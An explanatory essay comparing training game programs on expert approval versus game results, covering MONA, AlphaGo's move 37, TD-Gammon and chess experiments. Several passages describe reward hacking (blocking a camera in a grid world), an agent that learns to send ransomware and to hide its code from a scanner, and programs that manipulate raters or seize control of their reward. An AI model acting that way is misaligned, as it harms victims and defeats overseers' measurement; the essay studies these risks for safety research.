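The proof treats the opponent as a fixed part of the task, so the guarantee covers only the kind of opponent the rater had in mind. A player who must prepare for the best possible reply needs a different analysis. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) provides one for the related problem of how much performance is lost when values are inaccurate.

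### Why the program may still miss move 37

Farquhar and colleagues describe their method as giving one step of improvement over the expert, while imitation gives none. The program may choose a better move than the expert would, but the method scores that move as if the expert will make all the later ones.

A sacrifice may work only if the player follows it with a second unusual move, one the expert would not find. The sacrifice loses when the expert plays on from it, so it gets a low score and the program avoids it. The program might well have found the second move, because the expert would see its point once it was on the board, but the program never reaches the position where that move is possible. AlphaGo's six stones on the second line pose the same problem over a longer sequence.

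The rater could fix this by scoring the moves again, this time by how well the trained program would do after each one. The program would now find the second move, so the sacrifice would get a high score in the next round. In a finite game, enough rounds lead to perfect play. But from the second round on, the rater has to know how well a player stronger than himself would do. AlphaZero gets that information from the results of its own games.

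Looking further ahead before asking for a score also helps. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that improving a policy one step at a time is not necessarily best, and that programs that look several steps ahead, for instance with a tree search like AlphaGo's, can do noticeably better. Farquhar and colleagues allow for a version of MONA that counts rewards over the next few steps and adds approval at the end. In the middle of a Go game there are no rewards to count, so the rater would in effect judge the position several moves later. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks that looking about ten moves ahead would often be enough for people to see the point of the engines' strange opening moves.

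Looking further ahead doesn't always help. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which a program that considers one step earns a total of 91, the maximum, and a program that considers two earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps is worse in the end. They use the example to explain why they can't prove more about how looking further ahead affects performance or safety.

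Filan suggested training a program like AlphaGo on a 5-dan amateur's evaluations of positions to see how far it would surpass that level. Lindner liked the idea but expected that such a player would rate move 37 low. Filan agreed, though he thought a top professional in March 2016 might have rated it highly. Lindner guessed that the program would miss some exceptional moves but could still become significantly superhuman. Theorem C.4 allows both outcomes, since it guarantees only that the program is no worse than its rater.

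### Adding up the errors

Real raters make mistakes, and there is an exact formula for what the mistakes cost. Let V(s) be the chance of winning from position s with perfect play, which is the Q of the best move there. Then V(s) − Q(s, a) is what the program gives up by choosing a, and

total loss = expected sum, over the positions reached, of V(s) − Q(s, a)

where both V and Q assume perfect play afterwards. Suppose that perfect play would win 60% of games from the opening position. A program that gives up 6 percentage points in the middlegame and 4 in the endgame, and otherwise plays perfectly, wins 50%. The chance of winning also moves up and down with the opponent's choices, but V already takes these into account, so on average they add nothing. Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026), in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, state the formula for tasks with a fixed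 number of steps and trace it to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. The course notes *Performance Difference Lemma* give a general version that compares any two policies. Applied to the expert and the program, it proves Theorem C.4 in one line, because every term in the sum is then zero or positive.

A rater's errors, however large, matter only in positions the trained program reaches. But if he overrates a type of position, the program will learn to steer towards it, and his errors there will affect many games.

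If we know only how large the errors can get, we can still limit the damage. Suppose that no score is ever off by more than ε. The best move's score is then at most ε below its true value. The program picks a move with a score at least as high, and that move's true value is at most ε below its score. So each choice gives up at most 2ε, and over T moves

total loss ≤ 2εT

*An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) goes through this argument for tasks without a fixed end, in which each later reward counts for slightly less than the one before. The classic result for such tasks, from Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994), was meant to show that small errors in the values can't make play arbitrarily bad. The bound can still be very loose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which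 a 1% error in the values could cause a loss of up to 198%, and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite".

The bound is no tighter in Go. Each player makes about 75 moves in a typical game, so if a rater is never wrong by more than one percentage point, the bound on the program's loss is 2 × 1 × 75 = 150 points, which is more than anyone can lose. To guarantee a loss of 15 points or less, the rater would have to be accurate to within a tenth of a point on every move.

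The real loss should be far smaller, because the bound assumes the worst possible error on every move and many errors are harmless. A rater who underestimates every move in a position by 20 points still ranks them correctly, and one who mixes up two nearly equal moves barely weakens the program's play.

### A quiet move and a sacrifice

In a hypothetical position, a quiet move wins 52% of games and a sacrifice wins 58%, if the program plays on well. Raters put the quiet move at 53% on average but seriously underrate the sacrifice, at 35%. A program trained on their approval plays the quiet move and lowers its chance of winning by 6 percentage points. If such a position comes up in one game out of three, the program's overall win rate drops by 2 points.

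The raters underrate the sacrifice by 23 points, but the program would lose the same 6 points from any error large enough to rank the quiet move above the sacrifice. Overrating the quiet move and underrating the sacrifice by slightly more than 3 points each would be enough.

The size does matter when somebody tries to correct the error. Suppose that each rater's scores also vary at random around those averages, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the random parts are independent, averaging 25 raters divides them by √25, or 5, and leaves a standard deviation of 2 points. The shared error stays at 23. Assuming that the noise follows a bell curve, we can calculate how often the sacrifice gets the higher score:

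| | One rater | Average of 25 raters |
|---|---|---|
| No shared error (averages of 52% and 58%) | 66% | 98% |
| Shared error (averages of 53% and 35%) | 10% | About 1 in 10 billion |

A panel nearly always ranks the moves correctly if its raters don't share an error. If they do, the panel does worse than a single rater, who prefers the sacrifice by accident one time in ten. The panel's average would also look precise. A statistician would conclude from the spread of the 25 scores that the sacrifice wins between 31% and 39% of games, but the true figure is 58%.

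The difference is greater for a plan that takes several moves. Suppose a program had to get six such choices right in a row. Without a shared error, a single rater would approve the whole plan about 9% of the time, and a panel of 25 would approve it about 90% of the time. If the raters shared the error, the panel would almost never approve even the first move.

Results have the opposite weakness. The result of a single game contains very little information about one move, because a player who chooses the better move still loses 42% of the time. To tell 52% from 58%, a researcher would need about

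(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.52 × 0.48 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.06² ≈ 1,075

games with each move. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from two common standards: a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting one that exists. That makes 2,150 games to settle one choice, when a panel could score both moves in a few minutes. But more games keep shrinking the error in the results, and more raters don't shrink the error they share.

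A game program's network combines evidence from many similar positions, as AlphaGo's value network did, instead of relying on thousands of games from each one. The network can generalise raters' scores in the same way, and any prejudice against sacrifices that the raters share will then spread to positions none of them has seen.

### If the raters were right about human players

Now suppose the sacrifice leads to a difficult position, which the program wins 58% of the time when it plays well and a human wins 35% of the time. The quiet move leads to a simple position, which the program and a human each win 52% of the time. Experts tend to have a human player in mind, so their low score for the sacrifice may be accurate for humans.

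The program still plays the quiet move, and once it is strong it still gives up 6 points. But there is no longer a 23-point error to correct, so better raters or more time for each score would only confirm the 35%. The situation now fits Theorem C.4 except for the one-point error on the quiet move, which doesn't affect the choice. The theorem guarantees a program no weaker than the expert, and the quiet move is the right one for the expert.

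The experts' low score for the sacrifice is also right for the program early in training, just as defending a weak group is right until the program can save it without help. The sacrifice becomes the better move once the program plays the follow-up well in about 74% of its games and like a human in the rest, since 0.74 × 58 + 0.26 × 35 is about 52. After that, training on the low score steers the program away from the better move.

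A program trained on outcomes can adjust to this change, because its results with the sacrifice improve as its follow-up does. But it can also drop the sacrifice too early. While the program still plays like a human, about 130 games with each move are enough to show that the sacrifice is worse. If it then stops playing the sacrifice, it will get no results showing that the move has become good. Self-play programs therefore have to keep trying moves that look bad.

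With approval, someone has to change the question the rater answers. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to construct the score, in rough order of safety. In one of the safest, the rater imagines finishing the task himself and approves the steps that would help him. The researchers think this is probably too conservative, because the rater has to be able to carry out the whole plan. In the next, he assumes the program will continue but doesn't see what it does. The researchers expect this will often be the best choice, and they used it in their main experiments.

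For the sacrifice, the second method could raise the score from 35% to 58%, but only if the rater knows how well the program handles positions that he can't. He could learn this by watching the program win from such positions, but then his approval would depend partly on results. He could also trust the program, as Kasparov and his team trusted Deep Blue's stray rook move. Under the first method he needs to know only his own strength. That makes his scores more reliable, but they are wrong for a stronger player.

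### Noisy approval in a grid world

Farquhar and colleagues tested how inaccurate approval can get before training breaks down. They used a toy problem called Camera Dropbox, in which a program moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and is supposed to push one into a hole in the corner. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The program gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. It can get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole, which is reward hacking.

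To create the approval scores, the researchers first calculated the best policy for the intended task, with a reward of 1 for the first box and a penalty of 1 for each further box. They used that policy's values as the scores. This is close to the perfect rater of Theorem C.3, except that the rater knows the intended task and not just the flawed reward. They then added random noise averaging zero to the scores. They also varied how many steps ahead the training counted rewards, from one step (pure MONA) to the whole episode.

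With exact approval, the one-step program pushed a single box into the hole as intended, and programs with long horizons learned to block the camera. As the approval became noisier, the one-step program failed at the task more often. A longer horizon made up for this, because more of the real reward then counted in training. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the program did the task well without blocking the camera.

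Very noisy approval can be worse for safety than no approval. In another comparison, a program trained without approval again needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided reward hacking better than a program trained with very noisy approval.

The noise in that comparison had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as much as the reward for a box. Since each step carries a penalty of 0.01, a step towards the hole should score only about 0.02 higher than a step away from it. Some wrong moves lower the score far more, such as pushing a box to where the program can't get it out again. But for ordinary steps the noise was about 45 times the difference the program had to detect, so it is impressive that any horizon worked.

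Random noise is still an easier test than a shared error. Noise raises the score of a good step as often as it lowers it, and it is unrelated to the strategy, so some routes to the hole will keep good scores by chance. A shared error like the experts' distrust of sacrifices lowers the score of every step of one kind, and therefore of every route that needs such a step.

The grid world could include an error like that. The hole is in a corner, so a box can reach it only by sliding along a wall. Suppose the rater believes boxes should stay away from walls, and scores every position with a box against a wall 1.1 too low. This error is hardly larger than the typical noise in the experiment. But the task never starts with a box against a wall, and finishing it is worth at most 1, so a program trained on one step at a time would always leave the boxes in the middle and never finish.

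### Learned approval in 2026

Nobody can calculate perfect scores for a realistic task, so approval will have to come from people or from models that imitate them. To study this, Heath extended the grid-world experiment in March 2026 so that approval could be exact, noisy, deliberately misspecified or produced by a learned model. The learned version uses two simple classifiers. One predicts how likely a step is to belong to the intended behaviour and the other how likely it is to belong to reward hacking. The approval is the difference between the two predictions.

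| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, and only the last row comes from a new run. The learned approval prevented reward hacking, but the program behaved as intended in only about one case in eight.

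Short training may explain much of this weakness. The new runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath also ran most of the settings only once. He points out that a program that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack its reward, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. With longer training, the program might learn the task or start blocking the camera.

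The misspecified approval could have come closest to testing a shared error, but Heath gives no separate figures for it or for the noisy version. He describes both as relatively simple disturbances of the exact scores and leaves to future work correlated errors, the kind a panel of experts would share.

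## What happened when game programs learned from judgments instead of results?

Researchers were training game programs on the judgments of real experts decades before MONA, and a few also trained a matching program on results. An early comparison was in backgammon, where two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track. Landing on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start, and players can also line up checkers to block the opponent.

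### One expert or 200,000 games

In the late 1980s Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher and expert backgammon player, trained a neural network to score each possible move, much as a rater would under MONA. He explains why he gave this up in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*. The expert has to score terrible moves as well as good ones, because a network that sees only good moves learns to score everything highly. Experts also don't naturally think in scores, but compare the top few moves and pick one. So Tesauro recorded himself playing both sides of 400 games and trained a new network to rank the move he chose above every other legal move.

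He tested his networks against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. In 1992 he added a network that learned from results. It played both sides of each game, always choosing the move that led to the position it rated best. After every move, training shifted its earlier estimates towards the latest one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, compared it with an identical network trained on an expert's choices:

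| Network | What it learned from | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| 1989, scores | Scores for single moves | 59% |
| 1989, choices | Tesauro's choices in 400 games | 64% |
| 1992, choices | An expert's choices in over 15,000 positions | 59.4% |
| 1992, results | About 200,000 games against itself | 66.2% |
| Neurogammon | Recorded expert games, with hand-made features | 65% |
| 1992, results, with Neurogammon's features | Games against itself | 71% and still rising |

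The first two rows are weak evidence that training on choices works better than training on scores. The network trained on scores had about 8,000 adjustable numbers, the one trained on choices had about 300, and they received different descriptions of the board. The recorded games also contained only Tesauro's choices, so it isn't clear that the scores used in training were ones an expert would have given.

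The third and fourth rows make a much better comparison, because both used the same kind of network and the same description of the board. Each percentage comes from 10,000 backgammon games and should be accurate to within a percentage point. In another 10,000 games between the two networks, the one trained on results won 55%. But the network trained on the expert's choices picked the expert's move more often in 500 test positions.

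Tesauro had also tried both methods on simpler parts of the game. At the end, each side only has to take its checkers off the board. The best move is nearly always to take off as many as possible, and a computer can check this exactly. Here the networks trained on results only caught up with those trained on the moves an expert chose in about 1,700 positions. Training on results gave a clear advantage only in the full game, where the sides can still hit and block each other and good moves are much harder to recognize.

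Neither network was good enough to show that the expert's mistakes held back the network trained on the expert's choices. A human expert would win about 75% of games against Gammontool, so that network still had plenty to learn from the expert.

The amount of data probably mattered more. Tesauro estimated that the result of a game carries one bit of information, or two if a win can count double. An expert who chooses among 20 equally plausible moves provides about 4.3 bits. By this rough count, 15,000 choices contain at most 65,000 bits, and 200,000 games contain up to 400,000. A choice is more informative than a result, but an expert has to make it, while producing the results took only computer time, about two weeks on an IBM workstation for the largest network.

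The expert's style also caused trouble. The network learned the expert's habit of building blockades, which often led to complicated positions that it couldn't evaluate. The network that was trained on results preferred to run and attack, and its training gave it practice in the positions that followed. The blockades may have been good moves for the expert, who knew how to continue.

### The opening move that experts gave up

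Tesauro developed the last network in the table into TD-Gammon, which could test the experts. According to *Backgammon Books*, it trained on 300,000 games against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the first version lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players, about a quarter of a point per game. A later version that looked two moves ahead lost a 40-game session against former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

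TD-Gammon's opening moves differed from the experts'. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to "slot", which means moving a single checker from the sixth point to the fifth. The opponent would often hit this checker, but otherwise the player could quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to split the two checkers at the far end.

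In 1992 Robertie published the program's analysis of the two moves. The analysis used rollouts, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. The split had the better average. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared. Before 1992, a panel of the world's best players would have scored slotting higher almost unanimously, so they shared the error, and correcting it took results from rollouts and tournaments.

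Experts also approved a move that was probably a mistake. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made what looked like the obvious play. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved. TD-Gammon would have used half the roll to bring up its rearmost checkers, and this play scored nearly a tenth of a point better in its rollouts.

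The program whose choice was in question produced the rollouts, so they may be biased towards it. But they measure results, and Tesauro reports that even mediocre programs usually give reliable rollouts. Their errors tend to affect similar positions equally and cancel out when a player compares two moves. Errors in TD-Gammon's own estimates cancel in the same way. The estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, much more than the differences it had to detect, yet it usually ranked the moves correctly.

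### Copying human moves in Go

In the 2016 AlphaGo work, a policy network trained further on wins and losses beat its human-trained predecessor in more than 80% of games. It had the same structure as its predecessor and started with the same weights, so the further training must account for the difference. Without any search, the improved network also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

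The human-trained network was nevertheless better at proposing moves for AlphaGo's search, presumably because its suggestions were more varied. The search formula given earlier shows why variety matters. In an invented example, suppose the search keeps trying one move, which has a policy probability of 50% and an average result of 0.1. It will try a second move after 5 simulations if the policy gives that move a probability of 10%, but only after about 1,200 if the probability is 0.1%. Positions several moves ahead often get far fewer simulations than that, so the search would never try the second move there, even if it was better.

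AlphaGo's value network, which evaluated positions, worked better when it was trained on the results of games played by the improved policy than when it was trained on the results of games played by the weaker, human-trained policy.

Training on results can also work poorly when there are too few of them. Silver and colleagues first trained a value network on the winners of human games. Positions from one game look alike and all have the same winner, so the network memorized the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it was trained on and 0.37 on new ones. When they trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

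In 2017 the same team compared training on human games with training on self-play more directly. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted the human move 60.4% of the time, a record at that point, and at first played better than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours but remained worse at predicting human moves.

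In 2016, networks that predicted human moves more accurately made AlphaGo stronger. AlphaGo Zero shows that this relationship no longer holds once a program has a better source of moves than humans. The human-trained network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, even though it played worse than AlphaGo Zero. Its evaluations suited games between humans, much as an expert's do when the expert has a human player in mind.

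Both networks learned from moves and results, so this wasn't a pure test of judgments against results. The human-trained network learned to predict the winners of human games as well as the players' moves, while AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself. AlphaGo Zero could also generate as many games as needed, and it played 4.9 million in three days.

AlphaGo Zero's better-known victory, by 100 games to 0 over the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, is weaker evidence about the training signal because the new program also had a better network design. Two of the design changes each added about 600 rating points in a separate test. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but started from human games and kept some hand-made features, so this result doesn't isolate the harm done by human examples either.

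All of these Go programs copied human moves, which is different from learning from human approval. A game record shows which move the expert played but not what he thought of the 200 or so others, so a program that copies him can't learn which better moves he would have approved.

### Marks and comments from chess players

Chess annotators judge moves that other people have played. They mark a good move with "!" and a mistake with "?", double the symbol for extreme cases, and use other symbols to show which side is better. Annotations are easy to collect, but they don't strictly count as approval, because the annotator usually knows who won and may have consulted a computer.

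Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, used 86,767 annotated games, many of them with comments by grandmasters. Whenever an annotator had marked two moves in the same position differently, they recorded which move the annotator preferred, which gave them about 190,000 usable pairs. They used these pairs to learn new weights for the 16 features in the evaluation function of the open-source engine Cuckoo. In their tournaments, the original engine rated 2,966 and a version with random weights rated 2,332. The learned versions rated roughly 2,520 to 2,640.

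The problem may have been the learning method rather than the annotators' judgment. The engine matched the annotators' judgments on 66.2% of the pairs with its original weights, which a programmer had chosen, and on 65.1% with the learned weights. The method had therefore failed to find weights that fitted the annotators' judgments as well as the original ones did.

A second study, *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2014), added about five million comparisons based on the symbols for who is better. The engine learned much more from these than from the marks for moves, but it still fell short of the original. More of the same data hardly helped, and the engine underrated basic things such as the value of a piece. The researchers suspected that this was because annotators mark only interesting positions and don't bother to explain obvious mistakes, such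 as losing a queen for nothing.

To test this, they took positions that annotators had called decisive and removed another piece from the losing side. Adding these hopeless positions to the training data made the engine stronger, but it remained weaker than the original. Under MONA, the rater scores the steps the program actually takes, including silly ones, so this particular gap in the training data should be smaller.

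In *SentiMATE*, Kamlish, Chocron and McCarthy (2019) tried to train a chess program on what players write about moves. They collected comments from chess websites and trained one model to find the comments that evaluated a move and another to tell praise from criticism. This gave them about 15,000 moves labelled good or bad. They then trained a network on these labels, and the chess program used it to choose moves, looking one move ahead.

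The program won 81 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. Kamlish and colleagues stopped each game after 40 moves and used Stockfish to judge who was ahead, because their program had trouble delivering checkmate. It also beat a version of DeepChess, which learns from the results of games. Both programs could look only one move ahead, and the match consisted of two games because neither program varied its moves.

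This is a low standard, and some of the errors came from misreading the comments. The model classified "An atrocious display" as praise, though with low confidence. The comments came from players of all levels, and 15,000 labels are very few for chess. SentiMATE shows that a program can learn something from casual opinions about moves, but it's too weak to show how much a program could learn from good ones.

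### Can a program outplay the people it copies?

Copying doesn't always limit a program to the level of the players it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to continue records of chess games. The model sometimes played better than every player in its training data. They traced this to low-temperature sampling, choosing the most probable moves more often than the players did.

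Suppose weak players find the best move 40% of the time and divide the other 60% evenly among six mistakes. A program that copies these frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time. A program that always picks the most common move finds it every time, because each mistake is played only 10% of the time. But if 45% of the players make the same mistake, the second program will make it every time. Picking the most common move, like averaging several raters, corrects errors that differ between players but can make a shared error worse.

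Burns and colleagues (2023) studied a related question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a weak model to teach a stronger one to solve chess puzzles. They trained the weak model on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers and had it answer another 50,000. They then trained the strong model on those answers, including the wrong ones, and tested it on 5,000 new puzzles. Both models had already seen chess games in their general training, so the strong model could sometimes be right where the weak one was wrong.

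The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught correctly − weak model)

If the weak model solves 40% of the puzzles, and the strong model solves 60% after training on the weak model's answers but would solve 80% after training on correct ones, the strong model has recovered half the gap. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), a later study with the same three kinds of task, found that strong models recovered much of the gap in chess when the teacher was only slightly weaker than the student. With a fixed teacher, stronger students recovered a smaller share. In language tasks, larger students generally recovered a larger share, so chess puzzles seem to be an unfavourable case.

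This fits the idea that the judge's quality limits the learner, but the share can fall even while the student's score improves, because the denominator grows. The teacher also supplied only one answer per puzzle. When that answer was wrong, a full set of scores for the possible moves might have shown the student that another move was nearly as good.

### When Stockfish scores every move

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a much larger experiment with that kind of signal. The researchers took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion scores, or roughly 28 per position. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the scores. To choose a move, the program predicts a score for each legal move and plays the move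 with the highest one, without searching ahead.

The largest models played at grandmaster level, reaching a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans. The training needed no results from the program's own games. Each move got its own score, as in MONA, and all the foresight came from those scores. Scoring single moves can therefore teach a program to play extremely well and to make moves whose benefits come much later.

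The experiment also avoided the problems of the earlier ones, because Stockfish scored the obvious blunders that human annotators skip and applied the same standard throughout. The scoring took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor, or about a twentieth of a second per score. A grandmaster who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 4,700 years. MONA would probably need far fewer scores if the program had already learned the basics, but the comparison shows why nobody has run this experiment with a human judge.

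How well a program plays also depends on how it learns from the scores. *Stop Regressing* (2024), a follow-up by another group, used the same games and the same judge as Ruoss and colleagues but changed the training. Ruoss and colleagues had divided the possible scores into ranges and trained the network to pick the right one, so missing by one range counted as much as missing by twenty. *Stop Regressing* spread each correct answer over neighbouring ranges, so a near miss was penalized less. On a set of 10,000 puzzles, the original model had solved more than AlphaZero did without search. The new model solved about as many as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations per move.

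Later work has continued to use strong judges. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used Stockfish 17 to train a similar model and tested it on positions unlike those in its training data. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out that the original project was meant to transfer a search-based chess engine's knowledge to a network rather than build the strongest possible player.

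Networks trained through self-play can also reach this level without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network from the Leela project. BT4 plays at grandmaster level when it just picks the move its policy gives the highest probability, and it won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. Both training signals can therefore produce grandmaster-level play, but we can't tell from this which works better, since the networks and the amounts of training differ.

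The two methods also overlap. AlphaZero and Leela train their policies on their search's preferences, which are judgments of single moves made before the result of the game is known. But results keep correcting the search, so its judgments improve as the program gets stronger. Human raters get no such correction unless someone shows them results.

Stockfish isn't independent of results either, because Leela's scores helped train the evaluation network in Stockfish 14. Ruoss and colleagues' program may therefore have learned partly from results, through Leela and Stockfish. The experiment shows that a program can acquire a strong judge's ability by learning from its scores, but we still need to know how strong human judges are.

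Researchers still lack an experiment in which a judge scores every move and the program can become stronger than the judge. Filan's proposal to train a Go program on a 5-dan amateur's evaluations would be one such experiment. An easier one would repeat the 2024 chess experiment with Stockfish 8 as the judge, since its hand-written rules misjudged the trapped bishop in AlphaZero's eighth published game. If the new program learned to leave its own bishop trapped, researchers could measure how many games it lost because of this shared error. They could also test whether it still became stronger than a program that only copied Stockfish 8's moves.

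## Does the lesson hold where results can be mismeasured?

Researchers could rank the backgammon, Go and chess programs by having them play, and nobody doubted who had won. Most work people want from AI can't be checked this way, so people who agree about what happened at move 37 draw opposite conclusions about how to train programs for that work.

### Two readings of move 37

One conclusion is that training on human foresight gives up the best strategies. This holds even if move 37 wasn't brilliant. Conditions for human foresight in Go are about as good as they will ever be, since professionals study from childhood and every game has a clear result. They still shared errors about whole types of move, such as the early 3-3 invasion. Someone who judges research plans or new companies sees far fewer results and probably has worse foresight, so relying on their approval could give up more than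 it would in Go. A developer who accepts that loss may also lose to a competitor who rewards results.

Richard Ngo argued along these lines in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues cite him as a critic of short-sighted training. Suppose an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, sends an email. With outcome reward, the designer can wait for the reply, and training assigns credit to the earlier steps that led to it. A rater who gives approval must score the email before anyone has answered. Ngo concluded that such a rater must predict every mechanism the program should learn to use, and so must be more intelligent than the program. He thought that training AlphaGo this way would have delayed it by years or decades.

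The opposite conclusion is that rewarding outcomes finds strategies people cannot assess, which is good only if the reward measures outcomes correctly. Results settled the argument about move 37, because AlphaGo won and later engines trained on wins and losses rated the move as sound. If nobody could trust the score, people could not tell a brilliant strategy from one that exploits a flaw in the scoring.

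Suppose a program can find 10,000 strategies that no human understands (the numbers are invented). Five are brilliant, 20 exploit a flaw in the measurement, and the rest achieve little. Outcome reward reinforces the 25 with high scores, so a strange strategy with a high score has an 80% chance of being an exploit. More training doesn't help, because both kinds score equally well. Go has no such exploits, so a strange strategy that keeps winning is a good one.

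Both arguments can be right, because training on human approval can miss good novel strategies, while rewarding outcomes can let in harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues write that the balance depends on how much good or harm novel strategies could do and how likely a program is to learn each kind.

### Ngo's case against short-sighted training

Ngo also doubted that short-sighted training makes a program any safer. He pointed out that anyone who has approval scores can turn them into an ordinary reward:

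reward for a step = approval for that step − highest approval available at the next step

Suppose a rater gives one opening step 0.8 and another 0.6, and their best follow-ups get 0.7 and 0.5, respectively. Each opening step then earns a reward of 0.1, and the follow-ups, which end the task, earn 0.7 and 0.5. The totals are 0.8 and 0.6, the same as the opening steps' approval scores. A program that adds up these rewards over the whole task therefore learns the same preferences as one that uses only the approval scores.

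The algebra is correct, but a designer needs the approval scores to construct this reward. In practice designers reward things like tests passed or money earned, which can lead to very different behaviour. Ngo also accepted that the equivalence fails if the program can interfere with the scoring, which is the situation MONA is meant for.

Supporters of approval also argue that its errors do less damage. If the reward is slightly wrong, a program that plans over a long task may gain by seizing control of whatever produces the reward. A slightly wrong approval score usually just makes the program take a slightly worse step.

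Ngo replied with the example of a program that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a rater who scores each paragraph by imagining the rest of the book. If the rater imagines it in enough detail, propaganda for AI in the later chapters may sway him into approving the opening that leads to it. If he can't imagine that much detail, Ngo argued, he can't judge other complicated plans either, such as which bolts to make now for a rocket due to be assembled months later.

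That choice seems too stark. A manager can approve an order for bolts because the engineer's reasons make sense, without picturing the finished rocket. But the example shows that approval can reward a long-term plan to manipulate the rater.

When Filan put this argument to him, Lindner agreed that a manipulative program could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to produce one. Training improves a program through small changes, and the manipulation helps only if the program already plans far ahead. Filan then imagined a program that makes chemicals and happens to produce a mild intoxicant. The rater imagines feeling pleasantly woozy and approving of the result, so he approves now, and training pushes the program towards stronger chemicals. Lindner had no argument that MONA would prevent this, and said the question was how likely such cases were.

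Filan suggested that raters with a moderate amount of knowledge are the most dangerous. A rater who doesn't foresee the high reward has no reason to approve the step that prepares for it, and one who foresees both the reward and the trick behind it will disapprove. MONA fails when the rater sees that a plan will score well but not that it will do so in a bad way. Lindner thought this would be rare for a person imagining a plan, but more likely for a prediction market, where some traders might notice that an exploit will score well.

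The commentators in Seoul did not foresee what move 37 would achieve, so their approval would have given the program no reason to play it. MONA relies on raters similarly failing to foresee an exploit, so that they don't reward the steps that prepare it. A developer therefore can't easily give raters enough foresight to approve moves like 37 without also making them better at predicting which exploits will score well.

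### What Go has that most tasks lack

Go has exact rules, and at the end of the game both players can verify who won. A program can play millions of games at little cost and harm nobody when it loses. It also can't change the score except by playing. Few other tasks have all four advantages:

| Task | Rules | Final result | Repetition | Ways to distort the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Exact | Beyond dispute | Cheap | None within the game |
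| Machine-checked mathematics | Exact | Beyond dispute, if the formal statement means what people intended | Cheap | A badly written statement or a flaw in the checker |
| Writing code to pass tests | Exact for the code, often vague for the request | Only as good as the tests | Cheap | Easy tests, or code that recognises them |
| Running a business | Open-ended | Profit, which leaves out harm to others | Slow and costly | Fraud, misleading reports |

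Farquhar and colleagues give an example of the last kind, in which developers train an agent to make money with a computer. The agent discovers that it can send people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. If profit is the only measure, ransom payments count as much as money earned honestly. A scanner for malicious code might catch the agent, but if the developers also train the agent against the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

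Even with a perfect measure of the result, a program can still have weaknesses, as KataGo does with rings of stones. But an attacker who exploits that weakness wins the game, so the problem shows up in the result.

Mathematics resembles Go when a computer checks the proofs. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and how surprising people find the proof makes no difference.

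In November 2026, this kind of checking supported a result that many experts had not expected. It concerned how many operations it takes to multiply two matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for grids with n rows and n columns. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers thought it was exactly 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described opinions on the question as a matter of how people felt the world should be.

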